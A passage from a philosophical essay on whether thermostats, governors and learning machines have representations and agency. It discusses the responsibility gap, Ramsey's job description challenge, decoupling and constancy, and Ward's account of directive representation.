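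This vocabulary was useful when the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly "believed" that it was cold, or the furnace's thermostat might have wrongly "believed" that the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve: a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't". These words distinguish a wrong reading from a failed attempt, which need different repairs. A plumber could make the same distinction by talking about sensors and valves, so the case shows that the vocabulary is convenient but not that it is indispensable.

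In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced the Chinese room, Searle answered that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this without argument. He added that a real belief has a direction of fit, meaning it is supposed to match the world, and that it can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He held that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and AI researchers could not explain what makes minds special. Searle thought people talk about artefacts this way because tools are extensions of human purposes. In *Can Computers Think*, he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and said he admired McCarthy's courage.

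McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he was not ascribing beliefs to telephones and light switches. He ascribed beliefs only where doing so was the best way to express what someone knows about a system. An adult can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand what will happen. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if every set had at most one member, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

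Cibralic and Mattingly avoid much of this dispute, because ascribing representation to a thermostat does not imply that it has beliefs or a mind. Some of Searle's requirements also have rough counterparts in the device. Its reading can differ from the room's actual temperature, which can in turn differ from the setting. Nothing in a thermostat resembles a nervous or dogmatic belief, but explaining why the heating came on doesn't require one. Searle's remark about human purposes is harder to avoid, because it concerns where the standard for calling a reading wrong comes from.

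In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) accepted that one can predict a thermostat's behavior by treating it as a believer, but he considered it the most degenerate case worth considering. He doubted that its "beliefs" had much content, because the same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments. Nothing in the box is specifically about heat, so its "belief" amounts to little more than "the A is too F".

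Dennett then imagined improving the device with an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. The improved device also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and so gives its states more definite content. The additions also help with the candle. A plain thermostat has nothing to compare its reading with, but the improved one could see people shivering while its thermometer reads 25 degrees, and so have its own evidence that the reading was wrong.

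Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought that Dennett should have excluded the plain thermostat altogether. He proposed a "unity condition", on which explanations by beliefs and wants are legitimate only if they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal may chase a rabbit, dig for roots or wait beside a hole, and each time it does something likely to get it food, which unites the episodes. But if a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers everything it does. The plain thermostat is like the sea creature, because a rule linking readings to switch positions describes all its behaviour.

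McCarthy found unity across thermostats with different mechanisms, while Bennett wanted it across the varied behaviour of a single system. Bennett's kind is more relevant to agency. Mousetraps of many designs also share a description, but this doesn't make any of them more able to pursue mice. Bennett's condition gives a reason to think that the thermostat has a place on the scale of representation without being an agent. Cibralic and Mattingly could accept the condition for beliefs and deny that it applies to representation, but they would then need another reason to count a thermostat's behaviour as action.

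### Acting and owning an action

McCarthy offered a test that could supply such a reason. He wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Applying the test requires a model in which the intention can change while everything else stays the same. A thermostat passes if its setting counts as its intention. When the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is at 20, the heating comes on. Had the dial been at 16 and the room still at 18, the heating would have stayed off.

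The test does not rule out every accident. Suppose the wire to the boiler is cut, but the closing switch gives off a spark that, by a fluke, starts the boiler. With a lower setting there would have been no spark, so the output still passes the test. Cibralic and Mattingly's appeal to dispositions helps here, because the thermostat is not disposed to start boilers with sparks. It may not help with Davidson's climber. A nervous man might be reliably disposed to loosen his grip whenever he wishes to be rid of someone, yet still not let go intentionally. The minimal account distinguishes some actions from accidents, but "in the right way" is as hard to explain as it was for the standard theory.

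Ownership concerns whose action something is. On a natural reading, an output belongs to a system when the system's own states explain it. The visitor turned on the heating if it came on because they pressed the boiler's manual button, whereas the thermostat did if it came on because the thermostat's reading fell to 18. This is enough to identify the source of an event, which is useful when something goes wrong.

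Dretske credited the thermostat's wiring to the engineer's reasons, and its owner chose the setting, so a sceptic will object that it only carries out other people's plans. But serving someone else's purpose does not always prevent ownership, since a courier who delivers a parcel because a customer wants it delivered still performs an action of her own. Unlike the thermostat, though, the courier has reasons for taking the job and could refuse a parcel that was leaking acid. The thermostat cannot weigh its setting against anything. It owns its output in the sense that its internal states produce it, but it cannot choose which purposes those states serve.

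### The responsibility gap

Cibralic and Mattingly use their account to reconsider a problem about blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can suitably control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If an owner sets a thermostat to 2 degrees and the pipes freeze, the owner is responsible, but if they freeze because the sensor left the factory broken, the manufacturer is responsible.

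Matthias argued that machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. He imagined a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth didn't command it to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that constantly adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and not a sign of bad construction.

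Matthias thought that in these cases nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it. He called this the responsibility gap. It differs from simple bad luck, such as losing a remotely controlled rover in a sandstorm, because such machines are spreading and society is unlikely to give them up. Matthias concluded that the gap threatens the consistency of moral practice and the legal concept of liability.

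A plain thermostat creates no such gap, although it meets the minimal account's condition for representation. Its rule is fixed, and anyone can read it in the manual. A learning thermostat might be different. Suppose it detects over several months that a house is empty on weekdays and starts letting the temperature fall to 12 degrees. One Tuesday, a child with a fever stays at home. The owner did not choose 12 degrees, and the manufacturer did not know that the device would settle on it. The gap comes from learning and the resulting loss of control, so showing that a system has representations does not by itself show whether it creates a gap.

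Someone may still be responsible even when nobody could control a particular outcome. Matthias acknowledged that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without adequate warnings, but he treated this as a separate matter, though it may be what matters most to the people affected. A company that cannot predict a particular decision can still choose whether to sell the machine, how far the machine may depart from its initial settings and who can override it. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

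Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a control misalignment, control is not distributed among people as it should be. The case of the feverish child could involve either. Investigators might be unable to tell whether the company's engineers or its managers were at fault, or the family, who most needed to override the schedule, might have had no way to do so. Clearer records would help with the first problem and a manual control with the second, whether or not the thermostat is an agent.

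### Finding responsible and holding responsible

Cibralic and Mattingly argue that the debate about the gap conflates finding an agent responsible with holding an agent responsible. They think we must clarify the terms on which an agent is *in fact* responsible before we can resolve the gap.

In legal practice, the person found responsible for a harm is not always the one held to account for it. An inquiry may find that a driver who died in a crash caused it through carelessness, even though nobody is left to punish. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee negligently caused, although the employer did nothing wrong. In the same way, someone could find that a machine was responsible for an injury and hold its manufacturer to account. The apparent gap would then arise from assuming that whoever is found responsible must also answer for the harm.

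Philosophers disagree about whether being responsible or holding someone responsible is more basic. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to Peter Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, philosophers usually assumed that people are responsible because they have free will or the right capacities, and that this makes it appropriate to hold them responsible. Strawson argued instead that our practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment and gratitude, determine who is responsible.

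A common worry about Strawson's view is that a whole community could be mistaken about who is responsible. If most people began to blame young children as they blame adults, that would not make the children responsible. Defenders answer that a reaction must be *fitting* as well as common. The same issue arises for machines. Oimann and Tollon point to research in which people attribute moral responsibility to non-human agents, but people's anger at a machine does not settle whether that anger is appropriate.

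Oimann and Tollon find that philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap all treat being responsible as prior to holding responsible. This makes sense, because a gap appears when people want to hold someone responsible but nobody has the capacities that responsibility supposedly requires. Some philosophers on each side of the dispute over which comes first deny the gap. Cibralic and Mattingly ask first who is in fact responsible, so they appear to share the assumption of those who believe in the gap, though they offer a way to close it. Someone who agrees with Strawson would not expect an account of representation to settle the matter, because responsibility would depend on how people may fittingly respond to the machine.

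### What responsibility needs besides representation

Representation is not sufficient for responsibility in Matthias's sense, in which a responsible person can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a proper target of reactions such as blame and praise. A thermostat can be responsible for a cold bedroom only in the sense of causing it, as a stuck valve can. Oimann and Tollon report that standard theories of responsibility require most of the following: causing the outcome, intention, control and knowledge.

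A plain thermostat causes the heating to come on, and on the minimal account it has a state that might count as knowledge that the room is cold. It controls the temperature, but it does not control how it responds to the temperature. It also has no information about what a cold room does to a sick child. Cibralic and Mattingly claim that their account can support attributions of responsibility. If they mean that having representations is enough for responsibility, the thermostat is a counterexample. The claim is much more plausible if they mean that a system can be responsible without *mental* representations, but then a machine's responsibility depends on whether it meets the other conditions.

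Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility, as philosophers usually understand them, present no barrier in principle to responsible AI. They locate the difficulty in first-person representations, by which a system represents something as concerning itself. McCarthy's heating system lacked such a representation. It could not shut off the water, but it had no state representing that it couldn't. McCarthy imagined a better system that would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them.

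Even that system would not be a fitting target for blame, because it could represent that it had failed to close a valve without representing that the failure mattered to anyone. Oimann and Tollon describe the political theorist Heather Roff's work on autonomous weapons, which distinguishes *machine autonomy*, the ability to act without anyone's direct influence, from *moral autonomy*, which involves moral principles. Robert Sparrow adds that a weapon might be autonomous enough to excuse its developers and commanders but not enough to be responsible itself. If he is right, showing that a machine acts on its own representations could make a responsibility gap more likely, because it would strengthen the humans' excuse without shifting the blame to anyone else.

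Cibralic and Mattingly's distinction can be used to resist this result. An action can be the machine's own without excusing the people who released it, just as a dog's owner may be held responsible for a bite that was plainly the dog's doing. But this reply relies on rules about what owners and companies owe to others, and those rules don't come from the machine's representations.

### The objection to extending the concept of agency

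A critic could accept everything Cibralic and Mattingly say about how thermostats work and still refuse to call thermostats, or any existing AI system, agents in the sense that people are. The critic's objection is that calling a person an agent implies that others may ask for her reasons, expect her to take account of theirs, and blame her if she doesn't. If thermostats are agents, the simplest agents don't meet these expectations. Then either the word has changed its meaning, and the sceptic who said that machines are not agents was never refuted, or people will apply the old expectations to machines that cannot meet them.

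*Artificial agency and the game of semantic extension* describes the wider practice of stretching words such as "autonomous", "intelligent" and "moral" to fit machines. Writers often put the words in inverted commas to show their discomfort, and critics insist on the literal meanings. The paper examines how to make such extensions well and discusses their opportunities and risks. This approach is sensible, since many ordinary words have gained new meanings in the same way. For example, people now speak of a computer's "memory" without assuming that it recalls the past as a person does.

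The word "agent" is riskier because someone may benefit from the confusion. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that there may be an incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from companies and developers to opaque neural networks. They think agency emerges from social interaction and is inseparable from accountability, so whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the legal setting. On that view, examining a thermostat's strip or a model's weights could not establish that the thermostat or model is an agent. Their warning about blame is persuasive even for someone who rejects this theory. If a company said that its product "decided" to do something, the claim could be true on the minimal account and still distract from the company's decision to sell the product.

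Defenders of the minimal account can reply that the concept of agency has never been limited to beings who can answer for their actions. A cat stalking a bird acts, though nobody holds it morally accountable. Chai and Railton define agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents, which does not require moral accountability. Cibralic and Mattingly could also deny that they are stretching the concept. On their view, they are removing features that never helped to explain action, and without those features a definition may cover new cases.

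Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the concept of agency is for. If it serves only to explain how a system's states produce its behaviour, a separate theory can deal with accountability. If people also use it to pick out those who can give and respond to reasons, a definition built only to explain behaviour leaves out something they need. The example of the cat suggests that people use the concept in both ways, broadly for anything that acts and more narrowly for those who can answer for what they do. Cibralic and Mattingly's account may capture part of the broad sense, but calling a machine responsible would require evidence that the machine is also an agent in the narrow sense.

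## When a minimal account makes representation trivial

If a thermostat's use of its thermometer counts as representation, many other things have representations too. The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and shuts a valve. Immune cells respond to bacteria and start an attack on them. Critics of minimal accounts worry that "representation" then means little more than "cause", so calling something a representation no longer explains anything.

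### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey (2007) turns this worry into a general test, which he calls the job description challenge. Someone who claims that a brain or a computer contains representations should be able to say what those states do that makes them representations. Ramsey compares this to someone who claims that a part of an organism is a pump but, when asked how it works as a pump, says only that it absorbs a chemical. That answer describes a sponge rather than a pump, because a pump has to move material from one place to another.

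A theory of content does not meet the challenge by itself. A compass needle is about north because the Earth's magnetic field controls its position. Someone could fully understand that link without knowing that people read compasses to find their way. For Ramsey, this use makes the needle a representation. A theory of inner representations has to describe a comparable use in a system that nobody reads.

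An account of representation can be too demanding. An account on which a state represents only because some inner reader interprets it assumes a mind in order to explain one. Ramsey thinks Millikan's theory has a problem of this kind, because it leaves unclear how one part of a brain "consumes" a state that another part produces. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, points out that an account is also too demanding if it excludes states that scientists usefully regard as representations.

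An account of representation is too minimal if many things that represent nothing also play the role it describes. Ramsey thinks Dretske's theory has this problem. The theory explains representation entirely in physical terms, but Ramsey sees no reason to call what it describes representation.

Ramsey asks whether describing a system as representing helps to explain what it does, and he admits that answering takes judgement. He is not asking whether people can describe it that way, since they can describe a rock as believing that it should stay still, or whether they must, since physics can always describe the same events in other terms.

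### Receptors and the immune system

Ramsey's main target is the receptor, a state that some condition in the world reliably causes. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists three mechanisms that, according to Ramsey, researchers call representations on this basis alone: cells in the visual cortex that fire at edges, the frog's fly detector, and the Venus flytrap's prey detector.

Ramsey's counterexample is the immune system. When bacteria enter the body, certain white blood cells bind to them, multiply and help to destroy them. The response is reliable and useful, but Ramsey thinks nobody would say that its job is to represent infections. He concludes that receptors are only relays, which pass an effect along. If they counted as representations, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that particular conditions set off particular states in a thinker, a claim he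 finds remarkably boring.

The counterexample relies on how people ordinarily talk, which is less clear than Ramsey suggests. People say that the immune system mistakes pollen for a threat in hay fever and remembers a virus after a vaccination. If Ramsey calls this metaphor, he needs a way to tell metaphors from literal descriptions, and ordinary talk does not supply one.

A thermostat illustrates Ramsey's point. Suppose its metal strip bends with the temperature, which closes a switch and also moves a needle on the case. Someone who reads the needle learns how warm the room is, so on Ramsey's view the bend is a representation for her. He would call it a mere relay in the circuit, because the switch closes when the strip touches it and would close the same way if she pushed the strip with her finger. Cibralic and Mattingly count what happens in the circuit as representation.

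Ramsey does not think that using a receptor *because* it is reliable makes it a representation. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, reports Ramsey's example of a man who plants a tree to shade his yard. The man exploits a dependable link between trees and shade, but he does not learn anything from the tree.

Even if Ramsey is wrong and receptors do represent, almost anything with a sensor meets the minimal account's requirement that agents have representations. This refutes sceptics who say that machines have no representations, but it also makes finding them in a machine hardly evidence that the machine acts. The immune system would have representations too, and few people think it is an agent.

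### Whether the governor's arms represent speed

James Watt's steam-engine governor is about as simple as a regulating device can be. Its spinning arms rise when the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Van Gelder, who denied that the governor contains representations, described the movement of the arms with this equation:

acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

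Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, and n is the gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures friction. The spinning pushes the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction keeps them from swinging for ever.

When the angle of the arms is steady, its rate of change and acceleration are zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees if the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 44 degrees if it turns 50 times. At these speeds the angle therefore carries information about the engine. But if a heavy load suddenly slows the spindle from 60 turns to 50, the arms are still near 60 degrees for a moment, and Bechtel would say that they then misrepresent the speed.

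Van Gelder's point that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed constantly affect each other is a poor reason to deny that the angle represents the speed. A cyclist's sense of balance and her bicycle's lean also affect each other, but she can still be wrong about whether she is upright. Ramsey's objection to receptors is more convincing. The arm angle affects the valve only by pushing a linkage, and describing it as a push seems to leave nothing out.

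Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, traces the disagreement between Bechtel and van Gelder to different conceptions of representation. This is plausible, since they could agree about every movement of the engine and still disagree about whether to call the angle of the governor's arms a representation. Ward, who proposes a separate test for directive representations, sides with van Gelder. A minimalist who accepts the thermostat has little reason to exclude the governor, because both have a part that varies with some condition and another part disposed to respond to it.

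### A car with a map inside it

If thermostats and governors lack something that real representations have, a stricter account should say what it is. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, looks for mechanisms that work like maps. His example is a driverless car on an S-shaped track with walls. The car contains a small S-shaped groove, and a rudder slides along it as the car moves forward. The rudder turns the steering wheel, so the car follows the curve without touching the walls. He sets four conditions for such a mechanism, and the simplest version of the car does not meet them all.

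The first is structural resemblance, which means relations among the parts of the vehicle match relations among the parts of what it represents. The groove bends where the track bends. The match need not be visual or complete. On a weather map, for example, the spacing of the lines matches differences in air pressure. But matches of this kind are easy to find. Morgan (2013) points out in *Representations gone mental* that a map of the New York subway might match the connections among some neurons in a reader's brain, which it surely does not represent. Gładziejewski therefore requires the mechanism's success to depend on the match. If an engineer straightens the groove, the car hits a wall, but it gets through if she then straightens the track to match.

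Action guidance requires another part of the mechanism to use the vehicle in doing its own job. The steering wheel has to turn to suit the track, and does so by following the groove. An example from Tonneau shows that resemblance and guidance together are not enough for representation. A key opens a door only if its shape matches the lock, but nobody would say that the key represents the lock.

Gładziejewski excludes the key by requiring decouplability, which here means that the vehicle can guide action without causal contact with what it represents. He distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The groove is weakly decouplable because the track affects neither the groove nor the steering wheel, but the groove is useful only while the car as a whole is on the track. To illustrate strong decouplability, he imagines a car that also carries a miniature car and track. Before setting off, it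 tries out differently shaped grooves on the miniature track and then uses the one that worked best, so it can prepare for a track it has not yet reached.

The last condition is error detection. No system can compare its map with the world from the outside, so Gładziejewski, following Mark Bickhard, treats failed action as the sign of a bad map. The car might have sensors on its sides that stop it after a certain number of bumps and send it back to the miniature track to choose another groove. Or it might measure its distance from the walls and compare this with what the miniature car recorded. Neither method requires the car to represent that its map is wrong, so error detection is much less demanding than the understanding of error that Davidson required of believers.

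However, failure does not always mean that the representation is wrong. A car with a perfect groove will also hit the wall if its steering jams, so a mechanism that changed its map after every failure would sometimes throw away a good one. To detect a wrong representation, the mechanism needs some way to distinguish it from other faults.

The table applies the four conditions to the devices discussed so far. The verdicts on the thermostat and the governor are extrapolations.

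| Device | Does it rely on structural resemblance? | Does the vehicle guide action? | Is the vehicle decouplable? | Can the device detect errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | Yes, if an ordered set of readings is enough | Yes | No, the air must heat the strip | No |
| Watt governor | Yes, on the same basis | Yes | No, the engine must turn the arms | No |
| Car with a groove | Yes | Yes | Weakly | No |
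| Car with a groove, a miniature track and bump sensors | Yes | Yes | Strongly | Yes, though not always the cause |

These verdicts do not prove that a thermostat lacks representations, because Gładziejewski claims only that meeting all four conditions is enough for a mechanism to be representational, not that each condition is necessary. To the objection that his account is too restrictive, he replies that it may have to be restrictive to ensure that the representations are real. He also names two scientific theories that meet his conditions, one of which is predictive coding. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its model of the world when the predictions fail.

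The other is Rick Grush's theory that the brain contains emulators, which imitate the body and its surroundings. An emulator predicts the feedback that a movement will produce, and the brain corrects the prediction when the real feedback arrives. Grush uses a method from engineering called Kalman filtering, which in its simplest form is:

new estimate = prediction + weight × (measurement − prediction)

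If the emulator predicts that an elbow is bent at 40 degrees, the sensory reading is 44 and that reading has a weight of 0.25, the new estimate is 41 degrees. The brain can also run an emulator without moving the body, which is how Grush explains imagery and planning.

Gładziejewski's conditions are not well suited to deciding what counts as an agent. He wants to explain *how* a system can do something, such as get round a track, and he says that his representations do not have the role philosophers usually give to beliefs and desires. The simplest car is better decoupled than a thermostat, but if someone moves a wall, the car will drive into it, whereas a thermostat responds when someone opens a window. Decoupling contributes to agency when it lets a system choose between possible actions, as it does for the car with the miniature track, but not when it only cuts a mechanism off from its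 surroundings.

### Absent bagels and approaching friends

Some philosophers make decoupling from the stimulus central to representation. Ward cites several, including Andy Clark and Rick Grush in 1999, for the view that a state represents something only if it can occur when that thing is absent or appears in different ways. In Ward's example, a state that represents a bagel should be able to occur when someone merely imagines one, and when she sees one in poor light or half hidden behind a cup. Nico Orlandi offered a similar condition in a 2014 book on vision, as an answer to Ramsey. On Orlandi's job description, a representation guides performance and does not depend on what is present in the stimulus.

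The phrase "can occur when the thing is absent" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, any sensor that can go wrong is decouplable, since a faulty thermostat can register a temperature that the room doesn't have. In the strong sense, a system must be able to *use* the state while the thing is absent, as people do when they plan or imagine. A plain thermostat fails this test because it cannot consider what it would do on a colder day. The strong sense excludes receptors, but it may also exclude the states behind much of what animals and people do when they simply respond to what they see.

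In Tyler Burge's 2010 account, constancies separate perception from mere sensory registration, and the thing represented need not be absent. If a friend walks from ten metres away to five, the friend's image on the viewer's eye becomes about twice as tall, but the friend does not seem to grow. Psychologists call this size constancy, and there are similar constancies for shape, distance, motion and colour. A state that followed the size of the image would register what was happening at the eye, whereas a state that stays the same while the image grows can represent the friend's height, a fact about the world beyond the eye.

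Constancy helps with the problem of the candle under the thermostat's sensor. Nothing in a plain thermostat ties its reading to the room rather than to the air around the sensor. A system with constancies has such a tie, because its state changes with the distant thing rather than with every change at the sensor.

Burge thinks that, roughly speaking, perceptual representation and constancy always occur together, but he does not offer constancy as a test that could settle disputed cases. He defines a constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same despite significant changes in stimulation, so anyone applying the definition must already know what representation is.

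Ward explains why so many accounts mention decoupling. Keeping something constant while other things vary is often hard for a system, and a representation helps explain how the system does it. A description of causes and effects is enough if a state always follows one stimulus, but if the same state occurs across many different stimuli because one distant thing causes them all, the explanation has to mention that thing.

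This is a better reason for a stricter account than the oddity of saying that immune systems represent. Cibralic and Mattingly want to keep only the features that explain action, and constancy explains how an animal can act successfully on the same object in different conditions. But they can reply that simple machines can also have a little constancy. Suppose a thermostat has three sensors in different parts of the room and acts on the middle reading. With a candle under one sensor, the readings might be 18, 18 and 25, and the thermostat would still act on 18.

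### Rupert's reply and other defences of receptors

Ramsey expects scientific uses of "representation" to share enough with the everyday notion to be recognisable. Rupert objects that science does not usually work like this. A scientist can stipulate what a term means and then test whether the concept helps explain the data. Rupert accepts that some link with everyday use must remain, such as tracking a thing and being able to misrepresent it. But he thinks Ramsey relies on too detailed a description, and he knows of no general rule for when a concept has changed so much that it needs a new name.

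Rupert also thinks that Ramsey's reasoning proves too much. Ramsey complains that reliable causal links exist everywhere, so they cannot be what makes something a representation. But electrostatic forces also exist everywhere, and biologists still use them to explain how cells copy DNA. The explanation depends on the particular arrangement in which the common ingredient works. In correspondence with Rupert, Ramsey answered that his real concern was that receptors do the same *job* in a brain as elsewhere, which is to pass an effect along.

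Rupert denies this, and uses the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex as an example. They help a person to see a table, and she may then put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep out an intruder. No fixed response follows from the firing of these cells. He proposes that a detector is a *mental* representation if it meets three conditions:

- It belongs to a system whose parts work together to produce intelligent behaviour.
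- It helps to produce behaviour directed at the very thing that it detects.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as certain kinds of learning.

For example, someone may have an internal unit that becomes active when her acquaintance John appears and helps to produce behaviour such as saying "Hi, John" or handing him something he once asked to borrow. The unit may also become active when she says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. Rupert rejects, on statistical grounds, the interpretation that the unit represents "John or Tom" and was right both times. That interpretation would fit her past behaviour slightly better, but would probably predict her future behaviour worse, because most of what the unit helps to produce concerns John. Rupert can therefore say that the unit misrepresented Tom.

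Rupert's defense of detectors does not extend to thermostats. He says that models of immune systems and climate control do not involve the kinds of process his conditions require, but he takes no position on whether such systems have nonmental representations. Cibralic and Mattingly can argue that they do, since they deny that representation has to be mental. But Rupert is free to stipulate a concept only if it helps to explain something. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and the same seems true of ascribing representations to it.

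Trained neural networks are better candidates for having representations on Rupert's account. He gives backpropagation, the error-correction method engineers used to train AlexNet, as an example of a distinctively cognitive process. A detector inside such a network would still have to help produce intelligent behaviour directed at what it detects, but the network would not be ruled out merely because its parts were detectors.

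Ward lists Mark Sprevak, Rosa Cao and Morgan among those who think Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly. Morgan goes furthest, arguing that the inner maps and models Ramsey accepts as real representations all qualify as receptors, and that all receptors qualify as such models. Morgan discusses the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account, which requires an inner system to match the structure of something outside, causal links to maintain the match, and the system to guide behaviour towards that thing. A thermometer comes close to meeting all three conditions. The positions of its strip have the same order as the temperatures, heat keeps the two matched, and the strip controls the boiler.

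If Morgan is right, a critic cannot accept maps as representations and dismiss receptors as relays. But this does not bring thermostats closer to having minds, because Morgan also finds structural representations in plants. Many plants have an internal clock that matches the cycle of day and night and helps control when their leaves open. The clock keeps running for days in the dark, so it seems to meet a fairly strict requirement of decoupling. Morgan concludes that structural representations may well be genuine, but that explaining memory and imagination will take a richer idea of representation. A minimalist can agree and put the richer idea in a theory of thought rather than in the definition of representation.

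### How finely to divide stimuli

Accounts based on decoupling also have an unsolved technical problem. A state is decoupled if it can stay the same across different stimuli, but this depends on what counts as a different stimulus. Ward gives the example of an object that moves one millimetre further away. If this counts as a different stimulus, even the earliest stages of vision are decoupled, because some of their states do not change. The thermostat would qualify too, because at 18 degrees its strip bends by the same amount whether the air is dry or damp, and whether the warmth comes from a radiator or the sun.

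The opposite happens if one divides stimuli very coarsely. If every view of a table counts as the same stimulus, a person who recognises the table from the front and from the side has responded in the same way to one stimulus, so her recognition no longer counts as an achievement. Burge's definition requires *significant* changes in stimulation, but he accepts that there are borderline cases and does not say how large a change has to be.

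Ward sketches two replies to the corresponding problem of how finely to divide behaviours, and both can be adapted to stimuli. One is that the right division depends on the purpose of the explanation. Vision scientists care whether an animal can recognise an object from the other side of a room, but rarely whether it has moved by a millimetre. Scientists do work this way, but it means that a state may be a representation for one purpose and not for another, which a realist will not want to accept. Whether a machine has representations would also depend partly on the purposes of the person asking.

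The other reply looks inside the system and counts two stimuli as different only if the part that uses the state treats them differently. A thermostat's switch does the same thing in damp air as in dry air, so these would count as one stimulus and the thermostat would no longer qualify. But constancy consists in treating different stimuli alike. If two views of a table count as one stimulus because a system treats them alike, the system has no difference to compensate for, and human vision would not qualify either. Ward notes the danger of circularity and leaves open whether the reply can be developed to avoid it.

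## Representing goals and keeping them consistent

Constancies and inner maps could make a system well informed without giving it a goal. A weather station, for example, might track the temperature accurately through fog, frost and a faulty sensor, but only record it. An agent also needs something that determines what it is trying to bring about.

Anscombe illustrated the difference between descriptive and directive representations with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if they say butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the basket. The detective's list is descriptive and the shopper's is directive. A system whose representations were all like the detective's could accurately record everything around it and still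 have no goal to act on.

### Ward's account of directive representation

A state can shape what a system does without representing anything to be done. Ward calls a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour a "trigger", and treats triggers as the directive counterpart of Ramsey's receptors. The heart's contractions send oxygen around the body, but they are not an instruction to the blood to deliver it. A motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle, makes the muscle contract when it fires, but the firing does not represent the command "contract". Examples of things that do represent something to be done are blueprints and the painted footprints that show travellers where to stand in an airport body scanner.

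Answers to Ramsey's job description challenge mostly concern states that track or model the world, so they do not explain this difference. Ward proposes that a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It makes a specific causal contribution to bringing about that outcome.
- It could do so through different behaviours.

Her main example is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a part of the brain that prepares movements. When the state occurs, the monkey grasps an object. The finger movements vary with the object's shape, how slippery it is and where the hand starts, but they all end in a grasp. A list of the muscle contractions on each occasion would not explain why such different movements have the same result. Larger goals work the same way. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in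 the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has.

The heart and the motoneuron fail because each has only one way to produce its effect. The heart can circulate nutrients only by contracting, and the motoneuron can make the muscle contract only by releasing a chemical where the two meet. Ward also applies this reasoning to Watt's governor. The angle of its arms does not represent how far the valve should open, because the arms can move the valve only by pushing one linkage.

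A causal contribution is specific if small changes in the state produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep the body balanced. Throwing a ball depends on these states, but they contribute to almost every other action too, so they do not represent "throw the ball".

The word "could" also matters because it includes a brain state that has always produced a grasp with the same finger movements but would have used other fingers after an injury. That state is a representation because the outcome would survive such changes, whether or not they ever happen.

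Ward's criterion parallels Burge's account of perception, except that the behaviour varies instead of the stimulus. In both, content helps to explain how a system keeps something constant. Cibralic and Mattingly demand this kind of justification for any condition on representation, but here it leads to a narrower concept than theirs.

### Price's rival account

In a 2001 book, the philosopher Carolyn Price argued that directive content must help to explain behaviour. On one reading, she ascribes such content when the same movement serves different functions on different occasions. A woman may raise her arm to greet a friend or to shade her eyes, so explaining why she raised it requires knowing her goal on that occasion. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so explaining it does not require a goal.

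Ward objects that this test ignores how a system works inside. A bacterium's flagellum, its whip-like tail, may move it towards food at one time and away from danger at another. This reading of Price implies that representations control the flagellum, however simple the mechanism that drives it.

On another reading, Price also requires that when the same movement serves different functions, different internal states produce it. Her example is the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. The same wing movements might take a bee to one patch of flowers in still air and to another in a crosswind, and a different dance would produce them in each case. Ward agrees that the dance is a directive representation, but for the different reason that a given dance brings bees to the same place however the wind requires them to fly.

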